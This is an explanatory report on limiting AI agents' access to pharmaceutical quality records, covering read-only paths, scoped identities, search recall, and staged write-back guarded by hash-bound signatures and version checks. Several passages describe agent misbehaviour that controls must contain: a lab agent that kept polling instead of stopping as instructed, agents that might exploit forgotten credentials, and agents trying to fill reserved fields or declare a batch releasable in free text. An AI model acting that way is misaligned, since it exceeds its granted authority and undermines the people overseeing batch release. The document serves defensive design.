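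There is better evidence that people tire of approving every step. Anthropic studied about a million tool calls by its customers' agents, along with sessions of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In the customer data, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. IMDA similarly considers continuous oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

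These findings transfer poorly to GMP records. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and Claude itself made that classification. Anthropic also sells these agents. Interrupting an agent may work well during a long programming task, but it comes too late once the agent has committed a change to a test result. The data do give a reason to avoid pointless approvals, which are also a problem when an agent drafts changes and a person commits them.

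*CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, advises most enterprises to begin with agents that only retrieve and summarise, or that prepare actions for approval. It would require a formal evaluation before high-risk agents act within limits on their own. The case for letting agents write directly then depends on whether those limits can catch the errors that matter. Software can easily check that an equipment number exists, but it has much more difficulty checking that the number belongs to the machine that made the batch.

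### Two laboratories where agents write

Two research groups have let agents operate instruments and write to records within limits.

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, connected an agent to an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample, to find which of six oxidant systems produced the most of an organic dye. People prepared a plate with 28 small wells, 24 for reactions and four for controls, and the agent chose which well's contents to inject into the instrument next.

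A researcher had to approve a campaign before the agent could start. The approval fixed the objective, the wells, the measurement method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections. Within those limits, the agent could submit wells, analyse and record the results, remeasure failed wells and close the campaign without further approval. It could not approve a campaign, exceed the injection limit, delete records or alter its own tool-call history. Software on the laboratory server and the instrument's computer checked each request.

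The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled the agent. Most of the other 11 were duplicates or instrument conflicts. In one stretch of almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results without a message from a researcher.

Twenty-six of the 28 wells gave usable data. Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant, and a separate analysis in the instrument vendor's software gave the same result. Three chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the product and judged it consistent with the evidence.

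Liu and colleagues then replayed the stored data in 23 simulated campaigns with different injection limits. With a limit of eight or more, the agent always identified the best well. It typically measured that well at about the seventh injection, against an average of 14.5 for a random order. The researchers tested only one plate and one model, and did not compare the agent with standard optimisation methods. In the single replay that allowed all 28 injections, the agent worked through the plate in order and did not reach the best well until the 21st. A limit can therefore change how an agent works as well as how much it can do.

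The approval step had the clearest weakness. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record. In a drug plant, this would mean changing an approved record outside the approval process. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so its performance in real operation is unknown.

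In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent more responsibility for the process itself. The agent wrote recipes for a machine that makes mirrors by sputtering, which deposits thin layers of material in a vacuum. The recipes were for mirrors with 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair meant to be 6.85 nanometres thick.

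The machine's 17 tools fell into three tiers. Twelve could only read; four could validate, upload, start or abort a recipe; and one sent commands directly to devices. The agent could use the tools in the first two tiers. The control software on the server checked each command against the agent's tier, and hardware interlocks applied as they would to a human operator. In the electronic laboratory notebook, the agent could read and write only in its own project. People entered every measurement used to judge the mirrors, so the agent could not improve its score by changing the data.

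Before the first run, the researchers set a 3% limit on thickness error. The first two mirrors missed the target by 20.5% and 19.6%, because carbon was building up about 30% faster than the laboratory's calibration record indicated. After receiving the measurements, the agent corrected its recipe and the error fell to 2.26%, then to 0.79% after another correction.

The recipe for the two failed mirrors had passed validation with no findings. An earlier run completed every step on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the glass and the machine had no sensor to detect it. The permissions worked in both cases, but they could not show whether the recipe would make a good mirror or whether there was any glass in the holder.

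The same problem appears in the notebook. In the first two chamber runs, the agent had permission to make its entries but arranged them in the wrong hierarchy, and a researcher had to restructure them. Penkov and colleagues list 16 defects and attribute none to the agent, but they separately describe five things it did badly. For example, when its uploads were rejected, the agent kept checking the machine's status instead of stopping as instructed.

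The study covers four scored mirrors, and the researchers never made the human-written recipe that was supposed to serve as a control. Nobody tried to break the permission system. Penkov founded the company that sells the control software and the notebook, although the paper discloses this and reports the products' defects in detail.

### From research laboratories to batch release

Parts of these designs would suit a drug maker. In both laboratories, software outside the model enforced the limits. The sputtering agent had no access to its own scoring data, and similarly, a plant's agent that drafts investigations should have no way to change the test results they rest on. The argument that authorised personnel can institute changes by approving a rule beforehand could also apply to approving a whole campaign in advance. It may be stronger here, because the researcher approved specific wells,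 a method and a maximum number of injections.

The results themselves are much less informative about batch release. A research group expects failures and learns from them. Two bad mirrors used up chamber time and led to a better recipe. A wrongly released batch can reach patients before anyone measures the error, and correcting the next batch doesn't help those patients.

The risk of letting an agent remeasure a failed well depends on how much discretion it has. In the replays, the agent had instructions to treat an injection as invalid if a reference signal was too weak, retry it once and exclude the well if it failed again. That rule is sensible in a screening experiment, and a GMP laboratory could write a similar criterion into an approved test method. But an agent with general discretion to decide which measurements were invalid would be making the decision at stake in the 94.1% case,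 and could replace a true failure with a passing retest.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) includes a hypothetical case where the agent's role ends earlier, with detecting the problem, and it has no authority over the batch. The agent monitors a sterile filling line and flags a six-minute drop in air pressure to 8.2 millibar, below the minimum of 10.0. Eight hours later, after an investigation, the Qualified Person, who certifies batches for release in the EU, signs the release decision.

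The two laboratories give modest support for letting an agent write directly in narrow tasks, such as queuing a test that someone has already approved, but almost none for letting it release a batch. Langer and Vuolo would also bar agents from making final disposition decisions, changing validated process parameters or overriding quality gates.

### How much time read-only access gives up

The main objection to keeping agents away from official records is that it wastes much of the agents' value. Drapeau, who favours tight permissions, acknowledges that the economic value of agents comes from delegated work. An agent contributes little if a person still performs every retrieval, interpretation, decision and action.

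Langer and Vuolo give the main reply. They argue that the time spent on a deviation often goes into assembling its context, such as the batch history, equipment state, operator actions and materials, and that batch release stalls while people reconcile scattered evidence and resolve minor discrepancies. An agent can do much of this work with read access alone. They report no measurements of how the time divides, but they advise companies to measure their own triage, investigation and release times before introducing agents.

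Suppose an investigation takes 20 hours: 11 to find and compare records, 5 to write the report, 3 to review it and 1 to enter and route it. An agent that reads and drafts can help with 16 of them. Letting it also enter and route the report would save at most one more hour, unless the company also cut back review. In that case, most of the extra saving would come from people checking less, which the company should justify separately.

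Faster drafting saves hours of work but may not shorten the elapsed time. If the report spends two weeks waiting for an approver, faster drafting may only lengthen the queue. Safin and Balta note that automating a step other than the bottleneck can leave overall throughput unchanged. Direct writing would help only if the wait were for an approval that no rule requires. The chemistry campaign would have had such waits without the agent, because a person would have had to choose each next injection, including overnight. Direct writing therefore helps more in work with many small, dependent steps than in an investigation that ends in one large judgement.

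For most investigations, it seems better to have the agent draft changes and a person commit them by default. A company can later consider letting the agent write directly for individual actions where waiting for a person causes measurable delays. The objection to requiring approval is stronger for high-volume clerical changes, where approval may take longer than the change itself and a mistake does little harm.

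### Permissions for the failed assay

This table applies the procedure to the 94.1% result. By default, the agent drafts changes and a person commits them. The agency levels come from Safin and Balta, and the decision rights come from Drapeau. Only the tag correction is a candidate for the agent to write directly. The company would first need evidence from approved corrections that the agent rarely gets them wrong, and confirmation that no other process relies on the tag.

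| Action | Decision right | Agency level | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the assay result, raw data and batch record | Observe | 3 | Agent, without approval |
| Search past deviations and rank the similar ones | Observe, interpret | 3 | Agent, but the investigator sees the full search results and confirms the selection |
| Suggest possible causes | Interpret | 3 | Agent, and the investigator checks them against the raw data |
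| Create a provisional investigation report | Execute, on a draft only | 4 | Agent drafts, investigator edits and commits |
| Propose a severity class or corrective action | Recommend | 4 | Agent adds the proposal to the draft, and an authorised person decides |
| Correct a tag on an attachment | Execute | 5 | Agent proposes and a person commits, with direct writing possible later |
| Open a CAPA and assign its actions | Execute | 5 | Authorised person only |
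| Order a retest | Decide, execute | 5 | Authorised laboratory staff only, under the written procedure |
| Invalidate the 94.1% result | Decide, execute | 5 | Authorised person only, with evidence of a laboratory error |
| Approve the investigation, or release or reject the batch | Approve | 5 | Quality unit only |
| Change the agent's permissions or logs | None | 5 | Never the agent |

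## Building the read path

The read path is the software that fetches records for the agent. It has to stop the agent from changing anything and return the records that matter to the case. Ordinary access controls handle the first task well. The second is harder, because search results can look complete even when a record is missing.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the investigator of the 94.1% result asks whether this product has failed its assay before. The request might pass through these steps:

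1. The agent produces a tool call for a function named "find investigations". The inputs are the product, the test and a ten-year period.
2. The middleware confirms which agent sent the call, which user it is working for and what the task is. It rejects inputs in the wrong form, such as a date in the product field.
3. The middleware checks permissions. This investigator may read quality events from plants A and B but not plant C, so the middleware limits the search to A and B.
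4. The middleware puts the inputs into a query that developers wrote and tested beforehand, and runs it through an account that can only read.
5. It filters the results, removing fields the task doesn't need, such as operators' names.
6. It returns the records to the agent, each with its identifier, version and status, along with the time at which the source was last up to date.
7. It logs the request and the answer.

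At step 4, the model could write the query itself. People could then ask questions the developers had not foreseen, but nobody would have tested the query before it ran.

The version number matters because people reopen investigations. If the agent read a record in February and the site changed its root cause in March, a reviewer who looks up the record by identifier alone will see a different root cause from the one the agent read.

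*A Multi-Agent Audit Intelligence Framework For CDMO Quality Oversight* (Pandey and O'Connell, 2026) discusses a prototype that prepares audits of contract manufacturers. The prototype cites a document, a version and a retrieval path for every output. A program checks for these citations after the model writes its answer, so the requirement to cite does not depend on the model following a prompt. If the system can't cite a source, it returns a statement of uncertainty. These steps ensure that each claim has a source, but not that the search found the right one. Pandey, who built the prototype, warns that poor retrieval produces "confidently cited but wrong answers".

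### Live systems, replicas and extracts

The agent can read from the production system through its live interface, from a continuously updated replica of the database, or from an extract copied out on a schedule. The table gives typical properties of each, though products vary.

| Source | Freshness | Load on production | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live interface | Current when the agent asks | Every search competes with people's work | Only what the vendor exposes, but with the application's own labels and access rules |
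| Replicated database | Usually seconds or minutes behind, longer if copying stalls | Low | All the copied tables, but possibly without labels, calculations and access rules held in the application |
| Periodic extract | As old as the last run, often several hours | Concentrated in the run, which can happen at night | Only what somebody chose to extract, often without attachments |

If the laboratory invalidates a result at 09:00, an extract made at 02:00 will still show it as valid. That delay hardly affects a search through ten years of closed investigations, but it could mislead someone checking the current batch. It makes sense to use the live interface for the current case and an extract for the history.

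A copy also protects the official record, because a mistaken write to the copy doesn't change the original. But the copy can be missing records without anyone noticing. The company can compare the number of records by plant and year in the copy and the original, and investigate any difference. A search index is another copy that can become out of date. In Pandey's prototype, an approved change to a source document automatically triggers re-indexing.

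### Making read-only access hold

The strongest control is usually the database account's permissions. If the account can only read certain tables, the database will refuse any write, regardless of what the model or the middleware sends. The test system in *Benchmarking Local LLMs for Natural-Language-to-SQL Querying in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* used an account with read-only access to seven tables.

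Many vendors of hosted systems give customers an interface but no direct access to the database. The company then has to restrict the interface account to a read-only role, and the middleware should forward only calls on an approved list. Blocking calls by web request type is less reliable, because some interfaces use the same type to run a complex search and to create a record.

The agent's list of tools is a third control. It should include no functions that write and no general tools such as command shells. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The agent's environment should therefore contain no credential except the read-only one.

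An instruction in the prompt cannot replace these controls. In the benchmark, the prompt listed the tables each model could use and told it to return only a query. Software then checked that the query was valid, contained no forbidden commands and used only permitted tables. It rejected 4 of 60 queries from one model, 7 from another and 45 from a third, though not necessarily for trying to write data. The rejections show how often a small model can break explicit rules even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Malicious text in a record could make this worse.

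Drapeau cites Progent, a proposed system that applies fixed rules to an agent's tool calls, as one alternative to relying on the prompt. The company can test its own controls by logging in to a test copy of the system with the agent's account and checking that every attempt to add, change or delete a record fails.

### Reads that change something

Some calls with harmless names alter records. For example, a stored procedure (a small program kept inside the database) named "get batch status" might also update that status. In some databases, including Microsoft SQL Server, an account with permission to run a procedure can use it to change tables that the account could not change directly. An account that can read every table and run every procedure may therefore not be read-only.

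"SELECT" is the standard SQL command for reading data, but in SQL Server "SELECT INTO" creates a new table. A filter that checks only the first word would allow it, but the server would reject it if the account were properly restricted.

Reading can also disrupt other people's work. Some applications lock a record when someone opens it, so an agent that opens a deviation might prevent an investigator from editing it until the agent's session ends. A long query on a production database can delay an operator's data entry.

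Generating a report may change even more. If the agent requests a certificate of analysis to read the results, the LIMS might assign a document number, save the certificate and mark it as issued.

Vendors don't always document these effects. The company can look for them by running each function on a test copy while a second user tries to edit the same record, and comparing the database before and after. If anything changes other than the expected new entry in the access log, the function is a write, and the company should assess it as one.

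### Whose permissions the agent uses

The simplest approach is to run the agent with the investigator's permissions. The agent can then find whatever the investigator could find by hand, but it can also edit any record the investigator can. The log may attribute thousands of reads to the investigator without showing that an agent made them. *Back to the Future* warns that sharing credentials with agents creates gaps in accountability, and that an agent running on a user's local account can impersonate that user.

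A read-only shared service account avoids the editing problem, but it must be able to read everything any user might need. The investigator could therefore get plant C's records just by asking the agent. PIC/S's draft tolerates read-only shared accounts, but the account's own log still can't show which agent or user made a request.

These accounts often use a static API key, a long string that works like a password. NIST points out that the key does not prove who is using it, usually gives broad access, and often ends up in configuration files and logs.

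The third option gives each agent its own identity, with access limited to what the user is allowed to do and the task requires. Suppose the investigator can read and edit quality events at plants A and B, and the task requires reading them at plants A, B and C. The agent can read quality events at A and B. It can't read those at C, because the investigator can't, and it can't edit any, because the task doesn't require it. An agent that runs overnight has no user whose permissions can limit its access, so the company has to set its scope explicitly and name a person responsible for it.

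Existing standards can support much of this. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, lets software issue short-lived tokens with limited permissions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving an agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking that identity at every critical operation. A drug maker could use this check to block an agent if someone had replaced its model without validating the change.

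A separate identity takes more work to set up, and its narrower scope can exclude evidence. For example, plant C may have had the same assay failure two years ago. The middleware should therefore show the investigator that it did not search plant C, so that someone with wider access can repeat the search.

Some design problems remain open. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that combines data from several sources. Intersecting permissions does not settle the second question, because combined data can be more sensitive than any of its parts.

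### What NIST's draft profile recommends

NIST also gives more formal advice in its draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies its voluntary cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft recommends giving AI systems unique, traceable identities and credentials, so that an organisation can connect each system to its actions. It also recommends separate permissions and policies for AI systems, with agents receiving only the permissions their role requires. Both recommendations have priority 1, the highest of three levels, for organisations securing their AI systems.

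The profile warns that agents may reach data or tools that their users normally could not. It recommends binding each agent's identity to its credentials through cryptographic signing and mutual authentication, in which each side proves its identity to the other. This makes it harder for another program to pose as the agent, but a genuine agent could still show users data they aren't permitted to see. Preventing this requires a limit based on the user's permissions, as in the third option.

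The profile is a preliminary draft for organisations of all kinds and imposes no duties on drug makers. It drew more than 1,400 comments, many of them about agents. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a meeting in May, favours adding advice on agents to selected parts of the profile rather than creating a separate section. Its examples include an inventory of every tool and connector, permissions that expire, and an end to shared credentials. These measures fit the design described here, so a company has little reason to wait for the final text.

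### A test of queries written by models

The May 2026 benchmark tested whether small models could turn plain-English questions into database queries. All four models ran on a single laptop because the benchmark was for plants that do not want to send manufacturing records to an outside provider.

The database was synthetic, with seven tables and about 63,000 rows on batches, production equipment and cleaning cycles. The test had 60 questions (20 per area), of which 18 were easy, 24 medium and 18 hard. One investigator wrote a reference query for each question. Software checked each model's query, ran it if it passed, and compared the rows it returned with those from the reference query.

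The score for this comparison is the number of rows that appear in both results divided by the number that appear in either. A query that returns five of six correct rows and nothing else scores 5/6, or 0.83. If it also returns one wrong row, it scores 5/7, or 0.71.

| Model | Queries that passed the check | Average row overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 of 60 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 53 of 60 | 0.34 |
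| Mistral 7B | 15 of 60 | 0.13 |
| Meditron 7B | 0 of 60 | 0.02 |

The difference between Llama and Qwen in queries passed is not statistically significant. Meditron, which had extra training on medical text, failed at first mostly because the database description nearly filled its input limit. With a shorter description it produced queries for 28 of 30 questions, but none passed, so its medical training did not make up for its lack of skill at writing queries.

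The most important result is the gap between the two columns. Llama passed the check 93% of the time, but the rows its queries returned overlapped poorly with the correct ones. The check can establish that a query is read-only and uses permitted tables, but not whether it should have included open deviations as well as closed ones.

The overlap score probably understates how well the models did. It compares whole rows, so a query that finds the right batches but adds an extra column can score zero. A date limit that is off by one day can also lower the score sharply. An average of 0.30 is still low enough that the answers need checking before use, but it doesn't mean that 70% of the relevant records were missing.

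The system is designed to show each query to an analyst before it runs. The benchmark did not test this safeguard, since no people took part. It may also be weaker than it sounds, because the intended users are engineers and managers who can't write such queries. A better safeguard would be to have ordinary software translate the query's filters into plain words, such as "closed deviations only, plant A, since January 2024". An investigator could then notice that the search left out open deviations.

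The data were tidier than a real plant's, each model answered each question only once, and the person who designed the database also wrote the reference queries. The models are also far smaller than the best ones available in late 2026, which would probably do better. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what a current hosted model can do. But the check is weak whichever model writes the query, because a valid query can still have the wrong filter.

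### The missing sixth record

Recall is the share of relevant records that a search returns, and precision is the share of returned records that are relevant. If six past investigations are relevant to the tablet failure and the agent returns five of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 83%. The investigator sees five relevant records with correct citations and cannot tell from them that a sixth exists.

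Drapeau suggests several ways this could happen. An older investigation might use different terminology, so the search never matches it. Or the search might find the record, but the agent might discard it as unrelated. Better searching helps only with the first problem.

Pandey's prototype combines keyword search with a search by meaning, which can match "low potency" to "failed assay". It merges the two ranked lists using reciprocal rank fusion, which in its common form scores each record by adding 1/(60 + rank) for each list in which it appears. Another model then re-ranks the top candidates.

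This favours records that both searches find, which can work against an oddly worded precedent. A record ranked first by meaning but absent from the keyword list scores 1/61, or 0.016. A record ranked 50th in both lists scores 2/110, or 0.018, so it ranks higher. If the software passes on only the top five, it could omit the old "low potency" investigation even though one search ranked it first. A search for precedents should therefore have a generous cut-off and show the investigator where that cut-off fell. Pandey reports that exact regulatory citations ranked above loosely similar text in testing, but gives no figures for recall.

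To measure recall, a company needs test questions whose complete answers it already knows. It could build a set as follows:

1. Choose perhaps 40 past quality events from different products, plants and years, including some with unusual wording.
2. Have two experienced investigators separately label the relevant records for each event, without seeing the agent's results. If they judged only what the agent had returned, its misses would never enter the test.
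3. Where there are too many records to read, have them read the results of several different searches and a random sample of the rest.
4. Resolve their disagreements and record the reasons.
5. Run the agent on the same events and count how many of the labelled records it returns.

If the agent finds 184 of the 200 relevant records in the set, its recall is 92%. If each record independently had a 92% chance of being found, a search with six relevant records would find all six only 61% of the time (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). In practice, misses are likely to cluster, perhaps in records from before a plant changed its terminology. The company should therefore report how many searches found every relevant record, and break recall down by plant and year.

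Megas and colleagues advise organisations to choose measures that match their goals. In their example, false alarms matter most, which favours precision. Recall usually matters more in a search for past investigations, because an irrelevant record takes only a few minutes to dismiss, while a missed one could change the conclusion about the root cause. Megas and colleagues also warn that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can obscure the result. The agent that missed the sixth record would have an F1 score of 91%. Still, if a search returns 500 records to avoid missing one, the reviewer has to do most of the searching.

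In Pandey's proposed pilot, people do the same work as the agent by hand, and the pilot treats their result as correct wherever the two differ. This is cautious, but when only the agent finds a relevant record, it counts the find as an error. Having a third person judge each disagreement would be better. Synthetic records avoid this problem because their creators know the complete answer, though they may not reproduce ten years of changing terminology.

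A test set measures how the agent usually performs, but can't show whether it missed something in today's search. Each answer therefore needs an account of how the agent searched. The middleware should produce the terms, limits and counts from its own log, since a model asked to describe its search may get it wrong. For the tablet case, the account might look like this:

| Item | What the investigator sees |
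|---|---|
| Source | Replica of the eQMS, current to 08:55 today |
| Search terms | "assay", "out of specification", "OOS", "low result" |
| Limits | This product, plants A and B, last ten years, open and closed cases |
| Not searched | Plant C, because the investigator has no access |
| Matched | 48 records |
| Selected as relevant | 5 records |
| Excluded by the agent | 43 records: 30 for a different test, 9 for results above the upper limit, 4 duplicates |

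The model supplies the reasons for the exclusions, so the investigator should be able to open the 43 records and check some of them. Checking them could reveal a relevant investigation that the agent discarded. An investigator who remembers that plant B used to write "low potency" can also see that the term is missing and add it.

The account can't show a record that matched none of the search terms and that nobody remembers. A second search that doesn't depend on wording might find it, for example by retrieving every deviation that involved the same tablet press or lot of raw material.

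## Carrying a draft into the official record

After the agent finishes its searches on the failed tablet batch, it can write a draft investigation report, which does not change the official record. Moving the draft into the eQMS takes several steps, most of which guard against something going wrong after the agent writes the draft and before the record changes.

### The write-back sequence

1. The agent submits a structured proposal. It names the record to change, gives a value for each field the agent wants to fill, and lists the evidence for each value.
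2. The middleware checks the format, whether the agent may fill those fields, and whether items such as batch and equipment numbers exist in the company's reference data. It also checks that the record is still at the version the agent read.
3. The middleware creates a provisional record.
4. An investigator sees each proposed value beside the current one, with links to the evidence.
5. The investigator edits the draft, rejects it or signs it.
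6. The middleware repeats the version check and commits exactly what the investigator signed.
7. The middleware reads the record back and compares it with the signed content.

If a check fails before the commit, the official record stays as it was. If the comparison at step 7 fails, the record has already changed, and a person has to correct it through the company's usual procedure.

Four safeguards do most of the work:

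| Safeguard | Fault it prevents |
|---|---|
| A hash that binds the signature to the content | Someone alters the draft after approval |
| A version check | The record or its evidence changes while the draft waits |
| A single-use request number | A commit succeeds but the reply gets lost, and a second attempt creates a duplicate |
| A commit credential that the agent cannot reach | The agent skips the review and writes to the record directly |

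### What the agent may propose

A structured proposal puts each value in a named field, so ordinary software can check it. For the failed assay, the agent might propose these changes to an investigation numbered INV-0316:

| Field | Current value | Proposed value | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | T-2087 | No change | Middleware, from the MES |
| Assay result | Blank | 94.1% (limits 95.0 to 105.0%) | Middleware, from the LIMS |
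| Retest results | Blank | None reported | Middleware, from the LIMS |
| Related investigations | Blank | Five past records | Agent |
| Probable cause | Blank | Possible dilution error, not confirmed | Agent |
| Suggested severity | Blank | Major | Agent |
| Severity class | Unclassified | Not allowed | Authorised person |
| Laboratory error confirmed | Blank | Not allowed | Authorised person |
| Batch disposition | On hold | Not allowed | Quality unit |
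| Approval and signature | Blank | Not allowed | The signer |

The middleware copies the numbers straight from their sources, so the model can't miscopy 94.1 as 91.4. The middleware can also check that an equipment number exists and is the right one for the batch. If the agent names a tablet press for batch T-2087, the middleware can compare it with the press listed in the MES.

The agent may never fill in the fields marked "Not allowed", the closure of a case, or the date and stated meaning of a signature. The company should also reserve for people the fields that determine who reviews the record, because an agent that can choose a report's approver has some influence over the approval even if it cannot approve the report itself.

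Safin and Balta describe a suitable control, in which the write tool checks each proposal against a schema that omits the fields reserved for people. The tool rejects any proposal that doesn't fit the schema, whatever the model does. It seems best to reject the whole proposal, because dropping only the forbidden field would hide the agent's attempt to release a batch.

A schema can't control what the agent writes in a free-text field. The description of events could include the sentence "the batch is suitable for release", and the draft would still pass every format check. Only a reader is likely to notice that the agent has gone beyond its role.

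### Where the draft waits

Write staging holds an agent's proposed change as a draft until a person commits it. This moves the write from level 5 (committed) to level 4 (reversible) on Safin and Balta's agency scale, because the company can discard the draft without changing the official record.

The simplest arrangement uses the system's own drafts, if the system can create a record in one step and make it official in another (a two-phase write). An eQMS with this feature can keep the draft beside its investigation, and the investigator can work in familiar screens.

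If the eQMS has no such feature, the middleware can keep the draft in an external holding area until a person starts the commit. Safin and Balta note that this adds delay. People working in the eQMS also may not know a draft exists, so a second investigator could edit the same report in the meantime. This makes the version check more important.

Staging must also hold back anything the commit would send out. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which Safin and Balta cite for two-phase writes, sorts an agent's actions by whether software can delay or undo them. Its system holds emails and other irreversible actions until the whole transaction commits. In a test, it sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not.

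That result holds only if someone has classified each action correctly. Atomix also lets reversible changes take effect at once and undoes them if the transaction fails. This is reasonable for a hotel booking but not for a GMP record, where the change and its reversal would both stay in the audit trail. A drug maker should hold every change to an official record, even those that look easy to reverse.

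While a draft is waiting for a person to review it, the middleware should return "waiting for review" to the agent. If it returns "success" instead, the agent may write in its next summary that the site has filed the investigation.

### What the signature covers

A log entry showing that an investigator approved INV-0316 doesn't establish which text they approved. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about approval records in general: "Logs describe past events; they do not authorize the next action." In its design, the software must find an approval that matches an action before carrying it out.

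The match relies on a hash, a short code that software computes from content. The same content always gives the same hash, and even a one-character change almost certainly gives a different one. When the investigator signs the draft, the middleware computes its hash and stores it with the signature. It computes the hash again before committing the draft. If another program has changed "Possible dilution error" to "Confirmed dilution error" since the signing, the hashes differ and the middleware does not commit the draft.

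The hash should cover the report's text, the record number, every field, the versions of the evidence and the meaning of the signature. If it left out the record number, someone could attach an approved report to a different investigation. The middleware also needs one standard format for values, because otherwise an eQMS that stores 94.10 as 94.1 would cause a false alarm.

Investigators will often edit a draft before signing. Bindschaedler and colleagues store separate hashes of the original draft, the edit and the result, and only the result can go into the record. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* also keeps the edit itself, as a list of changes with the reviewer's reason. An optional flag shows whether the reviewer refined the agent's decision or replaced it. Rewording "possible dilution error" would be a refinement, while changing it to "no laboratory error found" would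 be a replacement. If reviewers often replace the agent's decisions, the company has a problem with the agent's judgement and not just its writing.

The evidence for this design is still thin. Bindschaedler and colleagues rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past reviews of software changes, translations and writing suggestions. The stored content matched its hash in all 252,386 cases that had content to check. This shows that software can keep such records reliably. However, the researchers did not test whether an agent could get around the approval, or compare the design with an existing approval system.

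The design also allows only one decision per approval step and leaves out approvals by several people. A GMP investigation often needs signatures from both an investigator and the quality unit. The natural extension is for both signatures to cite the same hash. If the quality unit then changes a sentence, the investigator has to sign again.

Each GMP draft should get its own signature, even if it resembles drafts people have approved before, at least until the company has tested a rule for skipping signatures on its own records. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on the translation data, letting short, low-risk passages through if they passed automatic checks. In roughly 63% of the additional cases that the rule let through, the original reviewer had edited the text. Many of those edits may have been stylistic, but the automatic checks, which covered length, terminology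 and structure, were poor at predicting whether a person would want to change something.

### A retest arrives before the signature

A draft may wait for hours, and the facts can change in that time. In this example, the draft waits in an external holding area while the laboratory retests the tablets under its written procedure.

| Time | Event | Version of INV-0316 (eQMS) | Version of sample S-5512 (LIMS) |
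|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | The agent submits its draft, and the middleware notes both versions | 7 | 3 |
| 10:30 | The investigator opens the draft and starts editing | 7 | 3 |
| 10:50 | An analyst enters a retest result of 94.6% | 7 | 4 |
| 11:05 | The investigator signs, and the middleware finds version 4 of the sample where it expected 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 11:40 | The investigator signs a corrected report, and the middleware commits it | 8 | 4 |

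At 11:05 the middleware blocks the commit. The draft still lists the retest results as "None reported", which was true when the agent wrote it, but the LIMS now contains a retest result that is also below the 95.0% limit. If the retest used a fresh preparation, a dilution error in the first test is a less likely explanation. Without the check, the official report would have omitted the retest result and suggested a cause that the result made doubtful.

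The check worked because it covered the LIMS sample as well as investigation INV-0316, which itself had not changed. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, tested a similar gap with an agent issuing refunds. After the software had approved a refund, they lowered the refund limit, which was stored separately from the order. A version check on the order alone let the refund through in all 100 runs, while a check that also covered the limit stopped it in all 100. The runs repeated one scripted scenario, so they show that the gap exists but not how often it would matter in practice.

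The middleware therefore needs a list of the evidence behind each draft, including the version of each record used. It can build this list from the read path, which already returns a version with every record. Missing entries are dangerous. When Lyu and colleagues randomly removed the one link that mattered from 10% of cases, about 10% of the unsafe actions went through.

New records are harder to detect than changed ones. Some laboratory systems might store a retest as a separate record and leave the sample's version at 3. Every version number would then match, and the middleware would commit the outdated report. To prevent this, the middleware can repeat the original query for all results on sample S-5512 and check whether the list has grown.

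#### Who keeps the version number

The middleware should record the version number when it reads the data and never ask the model for it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 3,456 proposed actions from three small models. When the check used the version number that the model had written, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, compared with none when it used the software's own record. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different version number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check passed.

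Larger models would probably copy the number more accurately. But there is no benefit in having a model copy it at all.

#### When the change is harmless

A version number also goes up after a harmless change, such as a correction to the sample's storage location. In a scripted database test by Zheng and colleagues, the version check blocked 80% of harmless changes. The alternative is to check specific conditions, such as "the investigation is still open" and "the sample has no new results". A check of this type blocked none of the harmless changes and stopped every unsafe write of the kinds it was designed to catch, but it missed all five additional hazards that its conditions did not cover.

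For an official record, stopping on any change to the source data seems the better default. If the only change is a corrected storage location, the investigator has to check it briefly and sign again, whereas missing a retest could put a false statement into the report. Frequent false alarms would encourage people to sign again without looking, but the company can reduce them by exempting fields once it has established that they never affect a conclusion.

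The refusal should make the second review quick. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system for agents that edit shared files. When it rejects an outdated edit, it returns the current content, a comparison showing what changed, and a list of other outdated inputs. In the tablet case, the investigator would see the 94.6% result highlighted and could correct the draft or send it back to the agent.

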